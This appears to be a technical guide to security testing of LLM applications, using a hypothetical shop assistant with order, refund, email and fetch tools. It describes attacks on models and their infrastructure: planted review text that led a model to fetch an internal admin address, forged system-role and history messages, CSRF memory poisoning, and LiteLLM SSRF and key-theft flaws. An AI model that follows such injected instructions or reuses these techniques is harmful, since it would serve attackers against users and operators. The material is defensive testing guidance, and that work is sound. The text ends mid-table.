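# Security testing of LLM applications: the API, the prompt and the tool call

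## How an LLM application handles a request, and where attackers can write

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and shows, stores or acts on the output. The model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that continues the text it receives. Companies use LLMs to build customer-support chats, coding assistants and document search, and in many of these products the model's output now triggers operations such as database queries, refunds and emails. Security testing of an LLM application checks whether a person who controls some of the incoming text can cause an operation or disclosure that the owner did not intend to allow.

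The best-known attack is prompt injection, text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, again ranked it first in the 2026 edition of its ten main risks for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The damage usually happens in more ordinary components than the model. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight familiar classes of web vulnerability and found that the model seldom creates the flaw. It carries the attacker's influence to a sink, a component such as a database, shell, browser page or URL fetcher that can do harm when fed untrusted text. A tester therefore needs to know the whole route from the chat box to the sink and back.

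### One request through a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant in a chat window on its website. The assistant has four tools, which are functions that the application can run when the model's output names them. `get_order` looks up an order, `refund_order` pays money back, `send_email` writes to a customer, and `fetch_page` downloads a web page, such as a courier's tracking page. The shop has set up three test users: customer A, customer B and a staff member who may open any order.

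Customer A asks where order 1042 is. The browser sends the question to the chat endpoint, the web address where the shop's server accepts messages. The request body is JSON, a text format that arranges data in named fields, and a session cookie identifies the sender as customer A. The request first passes through a gateway, a server that stands in front of another service and can authenticate, limit, log or refuse requests.

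Application code then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, one of which in this shop is to show customers only their own orders. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, then A's new question, then the results of retrieval. Retrieval searches stored documents (here help articles and product reviews) and copies the best-matching passages into the context. Many developers use an orchestration framework, a library such as LangChain, to assemble the context, call the model and run tools.

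The context also holds a definition of each tool, which is text like the rest. The definition contains the tool's name, a description, and a schema, which formally specifies the fields that the arguments must have and the type of each. OpenAI's service inserts these definitions into the system message, according to its developer guide *Function calling*.

For A's question, the useful output is a tool call, a request that the application run a named function with given arguments:

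```json
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "1042" } }
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request and other code performs the operation, so nothing has touched the order database yet. The shop's application parses the request, validates it against the schema and passes it to the tool handler, the application code that receives a tool call and carries it out. The handler for `get_order` queries the database. It should take the customer's identity from the session, never from the model's output. OpenAI gives related advice for refunds. If the application already knows the order number, the function should have no order parameter, and code should fill in the number.

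The application adds the handler's result to the context as text and calls the model again. Anthropic describes this as a loop in which, as long as a response arrives with the stop reason `tool_use`, the application runs the tools named in the response, appends the results and resends the conversation. Any other stop reason ends the loop. A program in which model output determines the next step is an agent. A's question might take three rounds. In the first, `get_order` returns a tracking link; in the second, `fetch_page` downloads the courier's page; in the third, the model returns the answer. Each tool result adds text from a new source, so the courier's page can affect what the model outputs in round three.

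That final answer is structured output, which is model output that must follow a stated format, usually JSON that fits a schema. The shop's format has two fields. `reply` holds the text for the customer, and `needs_staff` is a true-or-false value that sets whether the conversation goes into a queue for staff. Code checks the format, stores the reply and sends it to A's browser, which displays it. The browser page and the staff member's screen are both sinks, and the same text may appear on the staff screen an hour later, under an account with far more rights.

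A tester should also find out where each tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web fetching, on its own servers, and normally gives the result to the model before the application sees any response. If the shop had used that service instead of its own `fetch_page`, it would have no handler in which to check the address first. In this shop, `get_order`, `refund_order` and `fetch_page` run entirely in the shop's own code. The handler for `send_email` passes its calls to an outside mail company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP is now common enough that most testers will meet it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its developer kits above 400 million a month.

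Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that holds the conversation, enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. It creates one client for each server, and the servers provide the tools. Here the shop's application is the host and the mail company operates a server.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not an enforced control

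A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model takes in and puts out. The developer's system prompt, the customer's question and a stranger's product review are all in that sequence, and the model computes the next token from everything before it. An instruction in the system prompt such as "show customers only their own orders" is therefore part of the model's input, not an enforced access rule.

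David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A parameterised query gives the database engine the command and the user's value separately, so the engine can never run the value as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train a model to treat it that way, but the marks are only a convention, because the underlying mechanism does not itself distinguish data from instructions.

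*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) formally analyzes an application in which trusted instructions and untrusted content share one token stream, and no trusted component outside the model verifies where a passage came from. Only the tokens and the model's internal computation determine which text is treated as trusted. Under those conditions, there is always some attacker-controlled text with a nonzero chance of passing for a trusted instruction, and a second model that screens the same stream has the same weakness. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of such attacks is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space without enforced separation.

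Neither result shows how hard the attack text is to find, and a probability above zero can be very small. Both also concern decisions made inside the model. The impossibility result does not apply to a refund handler that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer, because that check does not depend on the model's ability to tell an instruction from a review.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how well rules in a system prompt restrict a tool. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site whose assistant has a single tool that fetches any URL. An administrative interface on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant's tool can reach it but an outsider cannot. The system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the assistant to refuse all others. With each of the seven models they tried, this rule stopped attackers who typed into the chat.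 The researchers then planted a concert review containing a false policy update, which said the list now included an administrative address, and had an innocent user ask about the concert. This attack succeeded in all ten trials on Llama 3.3 70B and failed in all ten on each of the other six models.

The trials took place in April 2026, when Llama 3.3 was already an old model, so the attack's success rate of ten out of ten is not an estimate for current models. It is also unclear whether the rule made matters worse on Llama 3.3. The researchers suggest it did, because the attack worked only six times in ten without the rule, but the planted text differed between the two set-ups. The finding that does carry over is that the same rule, in the same application, stopped the attack on one model and failed completely on another.

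Prompt rules are still worth keeping because they probably reduce the number of successful attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise considers most attempts to make models ignore instructions in text tagged as data to be best-effort heuristics. A tester who finds a shop's rule in the system prompt has learned what the shop wants, and should then look for the code that enforces it.

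### Attacker positions

An attacker position is what the attacker can write to. It matters because the same words have different effects depending on whose conversation they enter and what rights the tools run with. The shop has four attacker positions.

| Attacker position | What the attacker writes | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chat messages and other fields of the request | Through the attacker's own conversation |
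| Author of stored content | A product review, or a web page that `fetch_page` downloads | Through retrieval or a tool result, in somebody else's conversation |
| Other tenant | Notes and files in the attacker's own account | Only if the application fails to keep accounts apart |
| Third-party tool server | The description and the results of `send_email` | Through the tool list and tool results |

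An attacker acting as a user sees every reply and can adjust the next attempt. One who plants text in stored content usually sees no replies and may have left long before the text takes effect, but has the advantage that it takes effect in another person's conversation. If customer B hides an instruction in a review and a staff member later asks for a summary of recent reviews, any resulting tool call runs with staff rights. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has more rights than its caller and is led to use them on the caller's behalf. TicketOracle's threat model combined only these two positions. The attacker could use the public chat and a public form for storing text about an event, but had no password and no access to the internal network.

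A tenant is one of the parties whose data a shared system must keep separate. In the shop, each customer is a tenant. Text from B's private delivery note should never enter A's context, and if it does, the system has failed before the model produces any output. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an open guide to AI security, therefore recommends that testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials. They should fail a retriever that returns another user's passages, even if the model does not use them.

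The mail company's position is easy to overlook because MCP restricts what a server can see. By design, a server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This limits what the mail company can read but does much less to limit what it can write. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a paper on attacks that pass from one connected app to another, compares the arrangement with an operating system, whose kernel carries messages between programs without interpreting their contents. A language model in the same role takes each message into its context, where the message can change what the model does with the next one.

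Tool descriptions warrant as much suspicion as tool results. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its list of tools over time, and requires clients to treat a server's annotations about how a tool behaves as untrusted unless they trust the server. OpenAI's service places function definitions in the system message, so a description written by the mail company could end up right beside the shop's own rules. A server that looks harmless alone may also be unsafe when combined with others. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) locates the risk in the session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. For example, `send_email` becomes a way to leak private data once the same conversation also contains `get_order` and a page from the open web.

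### The four parts of a test

"Try to make the assistant leak something" is not yet a test, since two testers could disagree about whether it passed. A usable test names the attacker position; the entry point, meaning the exact field, document or page through which the text comes in; the forbidden outcome, the concrete event that must not happen; and the test oracle, the rule that decides automatically whether it did. For the shop, one test reads:

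- Attacker position: user. Customer B has logged in with B's own account.
- Entry point: the message field of the chat endpoint.
- Forbidden outcome: B receives any detail of customer A's order 1042.
- Test oracle: the test fails if a canary from order 1042 appears in any response to B's session, or if the log shows that the `get_order` handler returned order 1042 to that session.

A canary is a unique, harmless string that the tester plants in test data to recognise a leak. Here the tester puts one in the order's delivery note and another in its address.

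Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a public report from 2025 about a customer-service chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor supplied. Nothing checked who owned the order, and the numbers were predictable, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

The oracle has two parts because the text of a reply is unreliable evidence of a leak. A model may translate the address, abbreviate it or mention only the delivery date, and a search for the canary would then find nothing even though the data had left the database. It is just as easy to raise a false alarm. In one example from the OWASP AI Exchange, the test requests a person's phone number and searches for any series of digits, which in a shop would flag every order number. The same guide does advise, though, that effects beyond the reply are usually better detected further downstream than by scanning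 model output.

In one TicketOracle scenario, the administrative address returned an empty response, so the researchers used a server log, which was the only way to confirm that the request had arrived. In the other scenarios, they counted an attack as successful only if the assistant both made the request and repeated the result to the user. By that rule, a trial in which the assistant deleted a user's account but did not tell the user would count as a failed attack.

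Each attack also needs a benign control, a legitimate request similar to the attack that must still work. For example, when customer A asks for order 1042, the assistant must provide it. Without this control, an assistant that refuses every question would pass. Because the same input can produce different outputs, testers repeat each attack and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the forbidden outcome occurs.

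### Scope, and testing without the model

Security testing of LLM applications overlaps with two older practices, model safety evaluation and conventional penetration testing. In a model safety evaluation, evaluators send prompts to the model alone and grade whether it produces, for example, instructions for a weapon. In a conventional penetration test, testers attack servers, networks and code, mostly with methods that give the same result each time. LLM application testers look for forbidden outcomes in the deployed system, with its actual prompts, tools and permissions.

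TicketOracle shows how each of the older methods could miss the problem. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack in the experiment, so an evaluation of either model would have suggested that the application was safe. But the tool still fetched any address it received, and switching to a cheaper model would have made the application exploitable without any change to the code. A penetration tester probing the machine from outside would have found the administrative interface closed, because the open route ran through the assistant. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining the methods, since an MCP server can have ordinary web vulnerabilities too. It also recommends sending attack inputs through the system's own interface instead of straight to the model, so that the test includes the production filters.

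For penetration tests of agents, the AI Exchange divides the scope into four layers. In the shop they look like this:

- LLM reasoning: whether text in a message, review or web page redirects the model, for instance towards a refund nobody asked for.
- Tool execution: whether a handler accepts a call it should refuse, or arguments that somebody has tampered with.
- Infrastructure: whether the gateway's controls hold, whether keys leak, and whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its own logs.
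- Inter-agent communication: whether one agent can forge or alter messages to another. The shop has only one agent, so this layer stays empty until the shop adds, say, a separate agent for refunds.

The AI Exchange advises testers to set minimum coverage for each layer in advance and to report anything left untested as a finding. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements to verify within the layers, in twelve chapters that include separate ones on orchestration and MCP. It grades the requirements in three levels and recommends at least the second for most production systems.

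The AI Exchange advises testing the validation of tool calls without the model, which saves a great deal of effort. The tester writes the tool call by hand and sends it directly to the access-control layer or the API gateway. In the shop, a script with customer B's session requests `get_order` for order 1042, and the request should be refused. The test needs no clever wording, and without the model the result should be the same every time. If the order comes back, the shop has a flaw that no system prompt can repair, and the tester has found it without paying for a model call. The same method works on the mail company's side, where Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls.

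A refusal shows that the handler rejects customer B when the call arrives under B's identity, but not that the application attaches B's identity to the model's tool calls. If an orchestration framework ran every tool under one service account with full access, the application would pass this direct test and still show order 1042 to customer B in the chat, so the full conversation needs a test as well.

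## Requests, payloads and limits at the application's API

When a customer sends a message in the shop's chat window, the server receives an HTTP request. Anyone can rewrite that request with an intercepting proxy, a program that pauses web traffic to let the user edit it. A greyed-out button or a character limit in the text box does not prevent this.

For customer A's question, the browser needs to send very little:

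```json
{ "conversation_id": "c-731", "message": "Where is order 1042?" }
```

The browser sends the session cookie with the request, and the server can work out everything else. An application may accept far more, typically because its developer copied a model provider's request format, in which the caller supplies the whole conversation, the model's name, the tools and the settings. That format suits a trusted server calling a provider. If the chat endpoint accepts the same fields from a browser and passes them on, every customer can control them as the developer would.

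A tester records a normal request and replays it with one change at a time. Useful changes include adding fields that the browser never sends but the provider's documentation lists. To see what reaches the model, the tester replaces the provider with a stub, a small server that records every request from the application and returns a fixed answer. If a forged value appears in the stub's record, the application passed it on. This check gives the same result every time, whereas the model's answers to questions about its instructions can vary.

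### Fields that the client can rewrite

Each message in a provider's format has a role that marks it as coming from the developer (system), the user, the model (assistant) or a tool. Providers train their models to give system text more weight than user text, so a client that can choose the role can get its own text treated as system text. The server should label whatever comes from the browser as user text and reject any request that names a role. To check this, the tester sends a message marked as system, containing a canary, and searches the stub's record. The test fails if the canary appears there in a system message.

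Customer B can also forge the conversation history in applications that keep no record of it and have the browser send all earlier messages with each new one. B can insert an assistant message in which the shop promises a refund, or a tool message in which `get_order` reports that the parcel arrived broken. These claims then look like the shop's own records, whereas they would look like a customer's claims if B typed them into the chat. Application code may rely on the forged messages too, for example if it searches the history for a completed identity check before it allows a refund.

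The shop should store the conversation itself and accept only the newest message. If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can cryptographically sign the whole sequence of messages together with the conversation and the session. The tester then sends four requests, all of which should fail: one with a character changed, one with a message removed, one with two messages swapped, and one that replays A's signed history under B's session. B can still resend a signed version of B's own conversation from before a refund, so the refund handler still has to check the shop's payment records.

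The model's name should come from the server's configuration. A customer who can change it can pick the most expensive model, or an old one that follows planted instructions more readily, as Llama 3.3 did in the TicketOracle trials. If the shop wants to offer two modes, the server can accept "fast" or "thorough" and map each to a model. The tester sends a request naming another valid model and checks which model the application requested from the stub.

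The server should also build the tool list from the logged-in user's role. A client that supplies its own list might add `refund_order` to a page meant only for tracking parcels, or rewrite a tool's description. Two tests are necessary. In the first, the tester adds a tool to the request and checks whether it appears in the stub's record. In the second, the stub returns a call to a tool that the page does not offer, because an application can leave a tool off the list and still run it when a call arrives.

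A request field that configures a tool can let a caller run commands on the server. LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards requests to many model providers, had two endpoints for previewing an MCP server before saving it. According to Safety's *PyPI* (2026), a vulnerability notice, both accepted a complete server configuration in the request body, including the command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran that command on its own machine with its own privileges. Anyone with a valid key could do this, whatever their role. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

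Sampling settings control how the software picks each next token from the model's predictions. The best known, temperature, sets how random that choice is. Changing the temperature is seldom a vulnerability by itself, but it can make a rare failure more frequent, and an attack success rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another. The number of alternative answers per request matters more, because ten alternatives mean paying for roughly ten times the output. Customers do not need to control either setting, so the server should set both and reject any values the client sends for them.

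A client might reasonably be allowed to set the output length, but the server should use the smaller of the client's value and its own maximum. Testers should try a huge number, zero, a negative number and a word. They should also leave the field out, because code that checks the value only when it is present may fall back on the provider's limit.

The request body doesn't need a customer or tenant number, since the server can take both from the session. The tester sends customer A's number with customer B's cookie and expects an error or B's own data. A conversation identifier has to come from the client, so the server must check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer, just as it must for an order. B should not be able to read A's conversation c-731 or add to it. The check on adding messages is easy to forget, and without it B could write directly into A's context.

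Checking that a user owns an account does not restrict which fields the user can change. *PYSEC-2026-2600* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a LiteLLM endpoint that let users update only their own accounts but did not limit what they could update, so a user could change their own role. The flaw affects versions before 1.83.10.

Attachments come as an uploaded file, the identifier of an earlier upload, or a web address from which the server fetches the file. The server should identify an upload's type from its contents and cap the extracted text as well as the file size, because a small compressed document can expand enormously. File identifiers need the same ownership check as conversations. A web address is the riskiest form because it can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which attackers make a server send requests to a destination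 they choose, often one they cannot reach directly.

The security company Escape found this flaw in a LiteLLM endpoint that takes in documents for retrieval. The server fetched any address an ordinary user supplied, without checking the host or the type of address. Escape's test for the flaw is harmless and easy to copy. The tester supplies the address of a machine they control and checks that machine's log for the incoming request.

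Removing forbidden fields one by one is a fragile defence. LiteLLM tried it with `api_base`, which sets the address LiteLLM forwards a request to, and with several similar fields. As OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* explains, the checks did not cover every sensitive field, and they missed the same values when a client nested them inside another field, put them in the path or wrote them in the bracket notation of web forms. A client could therefore make LiteLLM send its stored provider credentials to another server. It is safer to build a new outgoing request and copy in only the fields the application needs. Returning an error for every unexpected field also helps, because it makes the refusal visible. Testers should try each forbidden field nested one level deeper and in every encoding the endpoint accepts.

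### A forged request from another website

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker gets an honest user's browser to send a request the attacker chose. Browsers can attach session cookies automatically, so if customer A opens a malicious page, that page may cause A's browser to send the shop a request with A's cookie. A server that checks only the cookie will accept the request.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply this old attack to an assistant's memory, the notes an application keeps between conversations and adds to later contexts. In their scenario, a user logged in to an AI browser or web assistant visits the attacker's page, which makes the browser send a request to the endpoint that writes memories. The request stores the false claim that a certain cryptocurrency wallet is the institution's verified payment address. The claim has no effect until the user asks for payment instructions,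 perhaps in an unrelated session, and the application adds it to the context.

A filter on chat messages would not catch this, because the entry never passes through the chat. A filter that looks for instructions in stored text could also miss it, since the entry can be a plain statement of fact. CSRF itself is a long-established web flaw, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this attack scenario by analogy with documented cases. They did not include it in their experiments or measure how often a model would act on such an entry.

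If the shop's assistant starts to remember delivery preferences, a tester can check, without running the model, whether another website can write to its memory. The tester logs in as customer A and, in the same browser, opens a page on another domain that submits a memory entry containing a canary. The forbidden outcome is that the canary appears in A's stored memories. The oracle should read the memory store directly, because an error on the screen does not prove that the write failed. In the benign control, A saves a preference on the shop's own page.

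The tester should send the entry as an ordinary web form as well as JSON, because browsers submit simple forms to other sites without first checking that the receiving server allows it. The tester should also use more than one browser, because browsers differ in how they treat a cookie with no stated cross-site policy. Some endpoints require an anti-CSRF token, an unpredictable value that the shop's own pages include and other sites cannot read. In that case, the tester should send the request without the token, and then with customer B's token in customer A's session.

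Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend such tokens, along with checks on the request's origin, restrictive cookie settings and explicit user confirmation of high-impact memories. They also recommend that the application record where each memory came from and prevent memories from overriding decisions about transactions. The chat endpoint needs the same test, because a forged message in A's name could trigger a refund even if the attacker never sees the reply.

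### What the API returns and the interface hides

The shop's interface displays only the `reply` field, but the response sent to the browser may contain much more. The user can read all of it in the browser's developer tools.

Streaming is a common reason that an API response contains more than the interface shows. To make an answer appear word by word, the server sends a series of small events over one connection. If the application relays the provider's events unchanged, they can include the names and arguments of tool calls. Orchestration frameworks may add events with tool results and retrieved passages. Suppose the stream includes the result of a `get_order` call, which is the complete database record, with the delivery address, a fraud score and a note by staff. The interface shows only the model's answer, which mentions only the tracking link, but the user's browser has also received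 the fraud score.

To test for leaks, the tester plants a different canary in each place that customers should not see, such as the system prompt, the staff note and an unpublished help article. After asking a few ordinary questions, the tester searches the raw responses for the canaries, including the headers and every event in the stream. The endpoint that reloads old conversations should be searched separately, because it may return stored tool messages that the live chat left out. Any canary found also identifies the source of the leak.

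Debug traces can also expose the model's context. Developers like to attach the full context and the timing of each step to a response, and the request field or header that turns this on may still work in production. Testers should try the debug switches that the framework documents. They should also cause errors with a malformed message, an oversized attachment and a stub that returns a provider error, because error handlers sometimes return the full failed request, including the prompt and credentials.

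If the server streams an answer as it arrives but the output filter checks only the finished text, the customer receives forbidden words before the filter can block them. A person watching the screen may miss them because the interface can quickly replace the answer with an apology. The tester therefore sets the stub to return a canary that the filter should block and checks whether it appears anywhere in the stream.

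The remedy is similar to the one for requests. The server should build each response from a short list of permitted fields and event types. Tool handlers should also return less data. If a fraud score never enters the model's context, it cannot leak through a trace, and users cannot extract it by questioning the model.

### Tokens, spending and steps

Model providers usually charge by the token, for both input and output, so anyone who can make an application process more text can spend its owner's money. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, uses the term LLMjacking for attackers running model calls on somebody else's bill, and describes it as the usual concern when an LLM gateway is open to the internet. A customer of the shop can run up its bill on a smaller scale, without a stolen key, by asking a question that is expensive to answer.

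Take an agent that makes 20 model calls for one user request, with an average of 100,000 tokens in each. It consumes 20 × 100,000 = 2 million input tokens. The figure can arise from quite modest pieces, because the application resends the whole conversation on every call. Suppose the first call contains 5,000 tokens and each tool result adds 10,000. The total is then

20 × 5,000 + 10,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 100,000 + 1,900,000 = 2,000,000.

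The sum in brackets grows with the square of the number of calls. The total would be 500,000 tokens with 10 calls and 8 million with 40. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the input for the 20-call request costs $6. Many providers charge less for input that repeats an earlier call, so the bill may be lower.

A limit on the number of requests doesn't account for how much input each one uses. The 20-call request counts as one, and so does a greeting that needs a single call of 5,000 tokens, although the 20-call request uses 400 times as much input. Under a limit of 60 requests an hour, one customer could use 120 million input tokens an hour, which would cost $360 at the same assumed price.

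Request limits still help against guessing. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list missing rate limits, along with the missing permission check, among the causes of the 2025 case in which the chatbot disclosed other customers' orders. But limiting the number of requests would not have been enough even there, because the visitor could ask for the shipping details of several orders in one message.

The shop needs limits at several levels, and each has its own test:

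| Limit | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Input tokens per model call | Have `fetch_page` download a very long test page |
| Output tokens per model call | Ask for the longest answer the API allows, then omit the length field |
| Model calls per request | Use a stub that answers every call with another tool call |
| Total tokens per request | Use a stub that keeps each call just under the per-call limit |
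| Tokens or spending per customer per day | Spread the use over several sessions of one account |
| Requests in progress per customer | Send many requests at the same moment |
| Spending of the whole application | Spread the use over many test accounts |

The stub for the third row keeps the agent loop running indefinitely unless there is a step limit. The first row matters because someone other than the person asking can raise the cost of a question. A long courier page or product review makes a customer's question expensive and could use up that customer's daily allowance.

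Simultaneous requests can exceed a daily budget that works when requests arrive one at a time. If ten arrive together, all ten may pass the budget check before the server records the cost of the first. The server can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost before each call and releasing the unused part afterwards. Testers should also close the connection halfway through a streamed answer, then check that the run stops and that the tokens already used count towards the budget.

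To check the application's own usage counter, the tester should compare it with the total usage in the stub's record or on the provider's bill. An unsigned web article, *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails*, claims, based on a review of reported LiteLLM problems, that budget counters drift without raising any error. This is weak evidence of how common the fault is, but the comparison takes little effort.

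Stopping a run at its limit can also be risky. Suppose `refund_order` succeeds in the fourth step and the run reaches its limit in the fifth. Customer A sees an error message and asks for the refund again. The tester should check that A does not receive the money twice. As a benign control, the tester should also check that a long but legitimate question still gets an answer.

### The LLM gateway

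An LLM gateway sits between the application and the model providers, unlike the gateway described earlier, which sits between the customer's browser and the shop's server. It stores the providers' keys, controls which users may call which models, forwards requests and tracks the cost. According to Shriki, LiteLLM is the most popular open-source LLM gateway.

On October 13, 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two LiteLLM flaws, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). LiteLLM's maintainers had already released an advisory for the first on April 3, which GCVE's *GHSA-53MR-6C8Q-9789* (2026) reproduces. In the first flaw, the endpoint that changes the gateway's configuration did not check whether the caller was an administrator, so any logged-in user could call it. Even a read-only account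 was enough, according to Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

Such a user could change the configuration to read files on the server, replace the administrator's name and password, and run Python code of their choice on the gateway. The endpoint has required the administrator role since version 1.83.0. The maintainers knew of no setting that would protect older versions and could only advise restricting who receives keys.

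CVE-2026-59823 is an SSRF flaw that let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server and capture the provider keys sent with them. Check Point says anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could take it over. Palmer gives 1.83.9 as the first version with both fixes.

Keys had leaked from LiteLLM by a similar route two years earlier. In version 1.38.10, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024), a user could put `api_base` into a chat request, and LiteLLM would send the request to that address with the OpenAI key attached. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.44.8. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that attackers sent more than 2,000 similar requests to Zenity's decoy servers between April and June 2026. Most targeted a different endpoint from the one the 2024 fix protects.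 A regression test for a flaw like this should therefore send the field to every endpoint that can cause an outgoing request.

Nobody should still treat LiteLLM 1.83.9 as safe. *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (OffSeq, 2026), published on December 6, concerns a critical flaw that lets people without an account read files. Upgrading has also been risky, because on October 21 LiteLLM's release pipeline published a compromised version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. A tester should record which version is running and check it against current advisories, including those about bad releases.

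Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, whom Palmer quotes, called the October findings "familiar application security failures". Conventional tests would have a good chance of finding them. The most useful test is a grid of roles and endpoints. The tester creates one key for each role, calls every administrative endpoint with each key, and checks that the API refuses the calls that the documentation says it should refuse. Check Point likewise advises companies to test whether limits on users' access are enforced.

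The grid has to include the contents of requests as well as the endpoints. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM authorizes a call in two layers, and the first checks only whether the caller may reach the endpoint. Obsidian's researchers combined three flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to administrator rights, and then to run code on the server.

Testing starts with default credentials because checking them takes a minute. Shriki's team scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication. On hundreds of them, the MCP endpoint also opened a valid session for any made-up access token.

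The shop's customers cannot exploit most of these flaws directly, because they have no accounts on its LLM gateway. The shop's application does have an account, however, and if the chat endpoint forwards fields it does not recognise, a customer's `api_base` reaches the gateway under the application's key, where it is indistinguishable from one the application set. Testers should therefore also send the routing fields through the public chat endpoint and watch the gateway's outgoing connections for an address the shop did not configure.

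## Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a retrieved review or a tool result. Rejecting every forged field doesn't prevent either kind, because the chat endpoint still has to accept the user's message and the assistant still has to read reviews and courier pages written by strangers.

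Injected text may be invisible to a person looking at the page the model reads. According to a summary of OWASP's current entry on prompt injection by Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, attackers can also deliver instructions through an image, an audio track or the assistant's memory. An instruction stored in memory can affect later conversations.

OWASP's definition is broader. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it covers input from a legitimate or malicious user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Under this definition, a customer could cause a prompt injection by innocently pasting in an email with stray instructions. The narrower definition is more convenient for planning tests because it requires the tester to name an attacker position, but an accidental case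 reveals the same weakness and belongs in the findings.

### What counts as prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In prompt injection, the attacker often requests something ordinary that they have no authority to request. Refunds and emails are part of the support assistant's normal work, so safety training gives the model no general reason to refuse them. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks well and still act on an instruction in a product review. Usage of the two terms varies, and the OWASP AI Exchange includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt injection test.

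The assistant can give a wrong answer without being attacked. For example, it might tell customer A that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30, even though nobody planted that number. To distinguish such mistakes from injections, the tester repeats the run with the same review without the planted instruction. If the assistant gives wrong answers just as often, the instruction was not the cause.

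The comparison with SQL injection is older and more misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a database runs as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this whatever the attacker types, but language models have no equivalent, as David C explained. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of LLM risks, told the security company ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem that enough care could largely avoid. He now considers that assumption false. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, another OWASP member, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

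A tester can confirm a fix by retesting when a developer has parameterised a query or added an ownership check to a tool handler. If the developer has reworded a system prompt instead, a retest can only show that the attack succeeds less often.

Users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. Suppose customer A writes that the courier's page explains how to book a new delivery, and asks the assistant to do what it says. The page says to choose a date and email it to the depot. An assistant that refuses has failed at its job. Now suppose the page also says to include the customer's last ten orders in the email. Both sentences are commands, and they may even have the same author, but only the first serves A's request, which does not appear on the page. A filter that looks only for commands in retrieved text therefore cannot distinguish the booking instruction from the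 one that would steal A's order history.

Other cases fall near the edge of the definition:

| Case | Prompt injection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B types that the shop has authorised the assistant to skip the damage check, and the assistant skips it | Yes, direct | B claims an authority that B does not have |
| Customer B falsely reports that a parcel arrived broken | No | B could tell a human clerk the same lie, so the refund process needs evidence |
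| A review advises other shoppers to ask for a refund, and the assistant issues one | Only in OWASP's broader sense | Nobody attacked, but the review caused a tool call |
| A review falsely says that a kettle is dishwasher-safe, and the assistant repeats it | No | The review supplies a false fact about a product and no instruction |

A false statement about the assistant's own rules is closer to an instruction than the claim about the kettle is, even if it contains no command. The false policy update in the TicketOracle experiment worked this way. Testers should include such statements in their attack collections, because a set containing only commands would miss them.

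### Planting the test text

The AI Exchange advises testers to list every external source of text that reaches the model and to test injection through each of them. For the shop, the list might look like this:

| Channel | How to plant the test text | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Send it through the public chat endpoint | The production filters are on |
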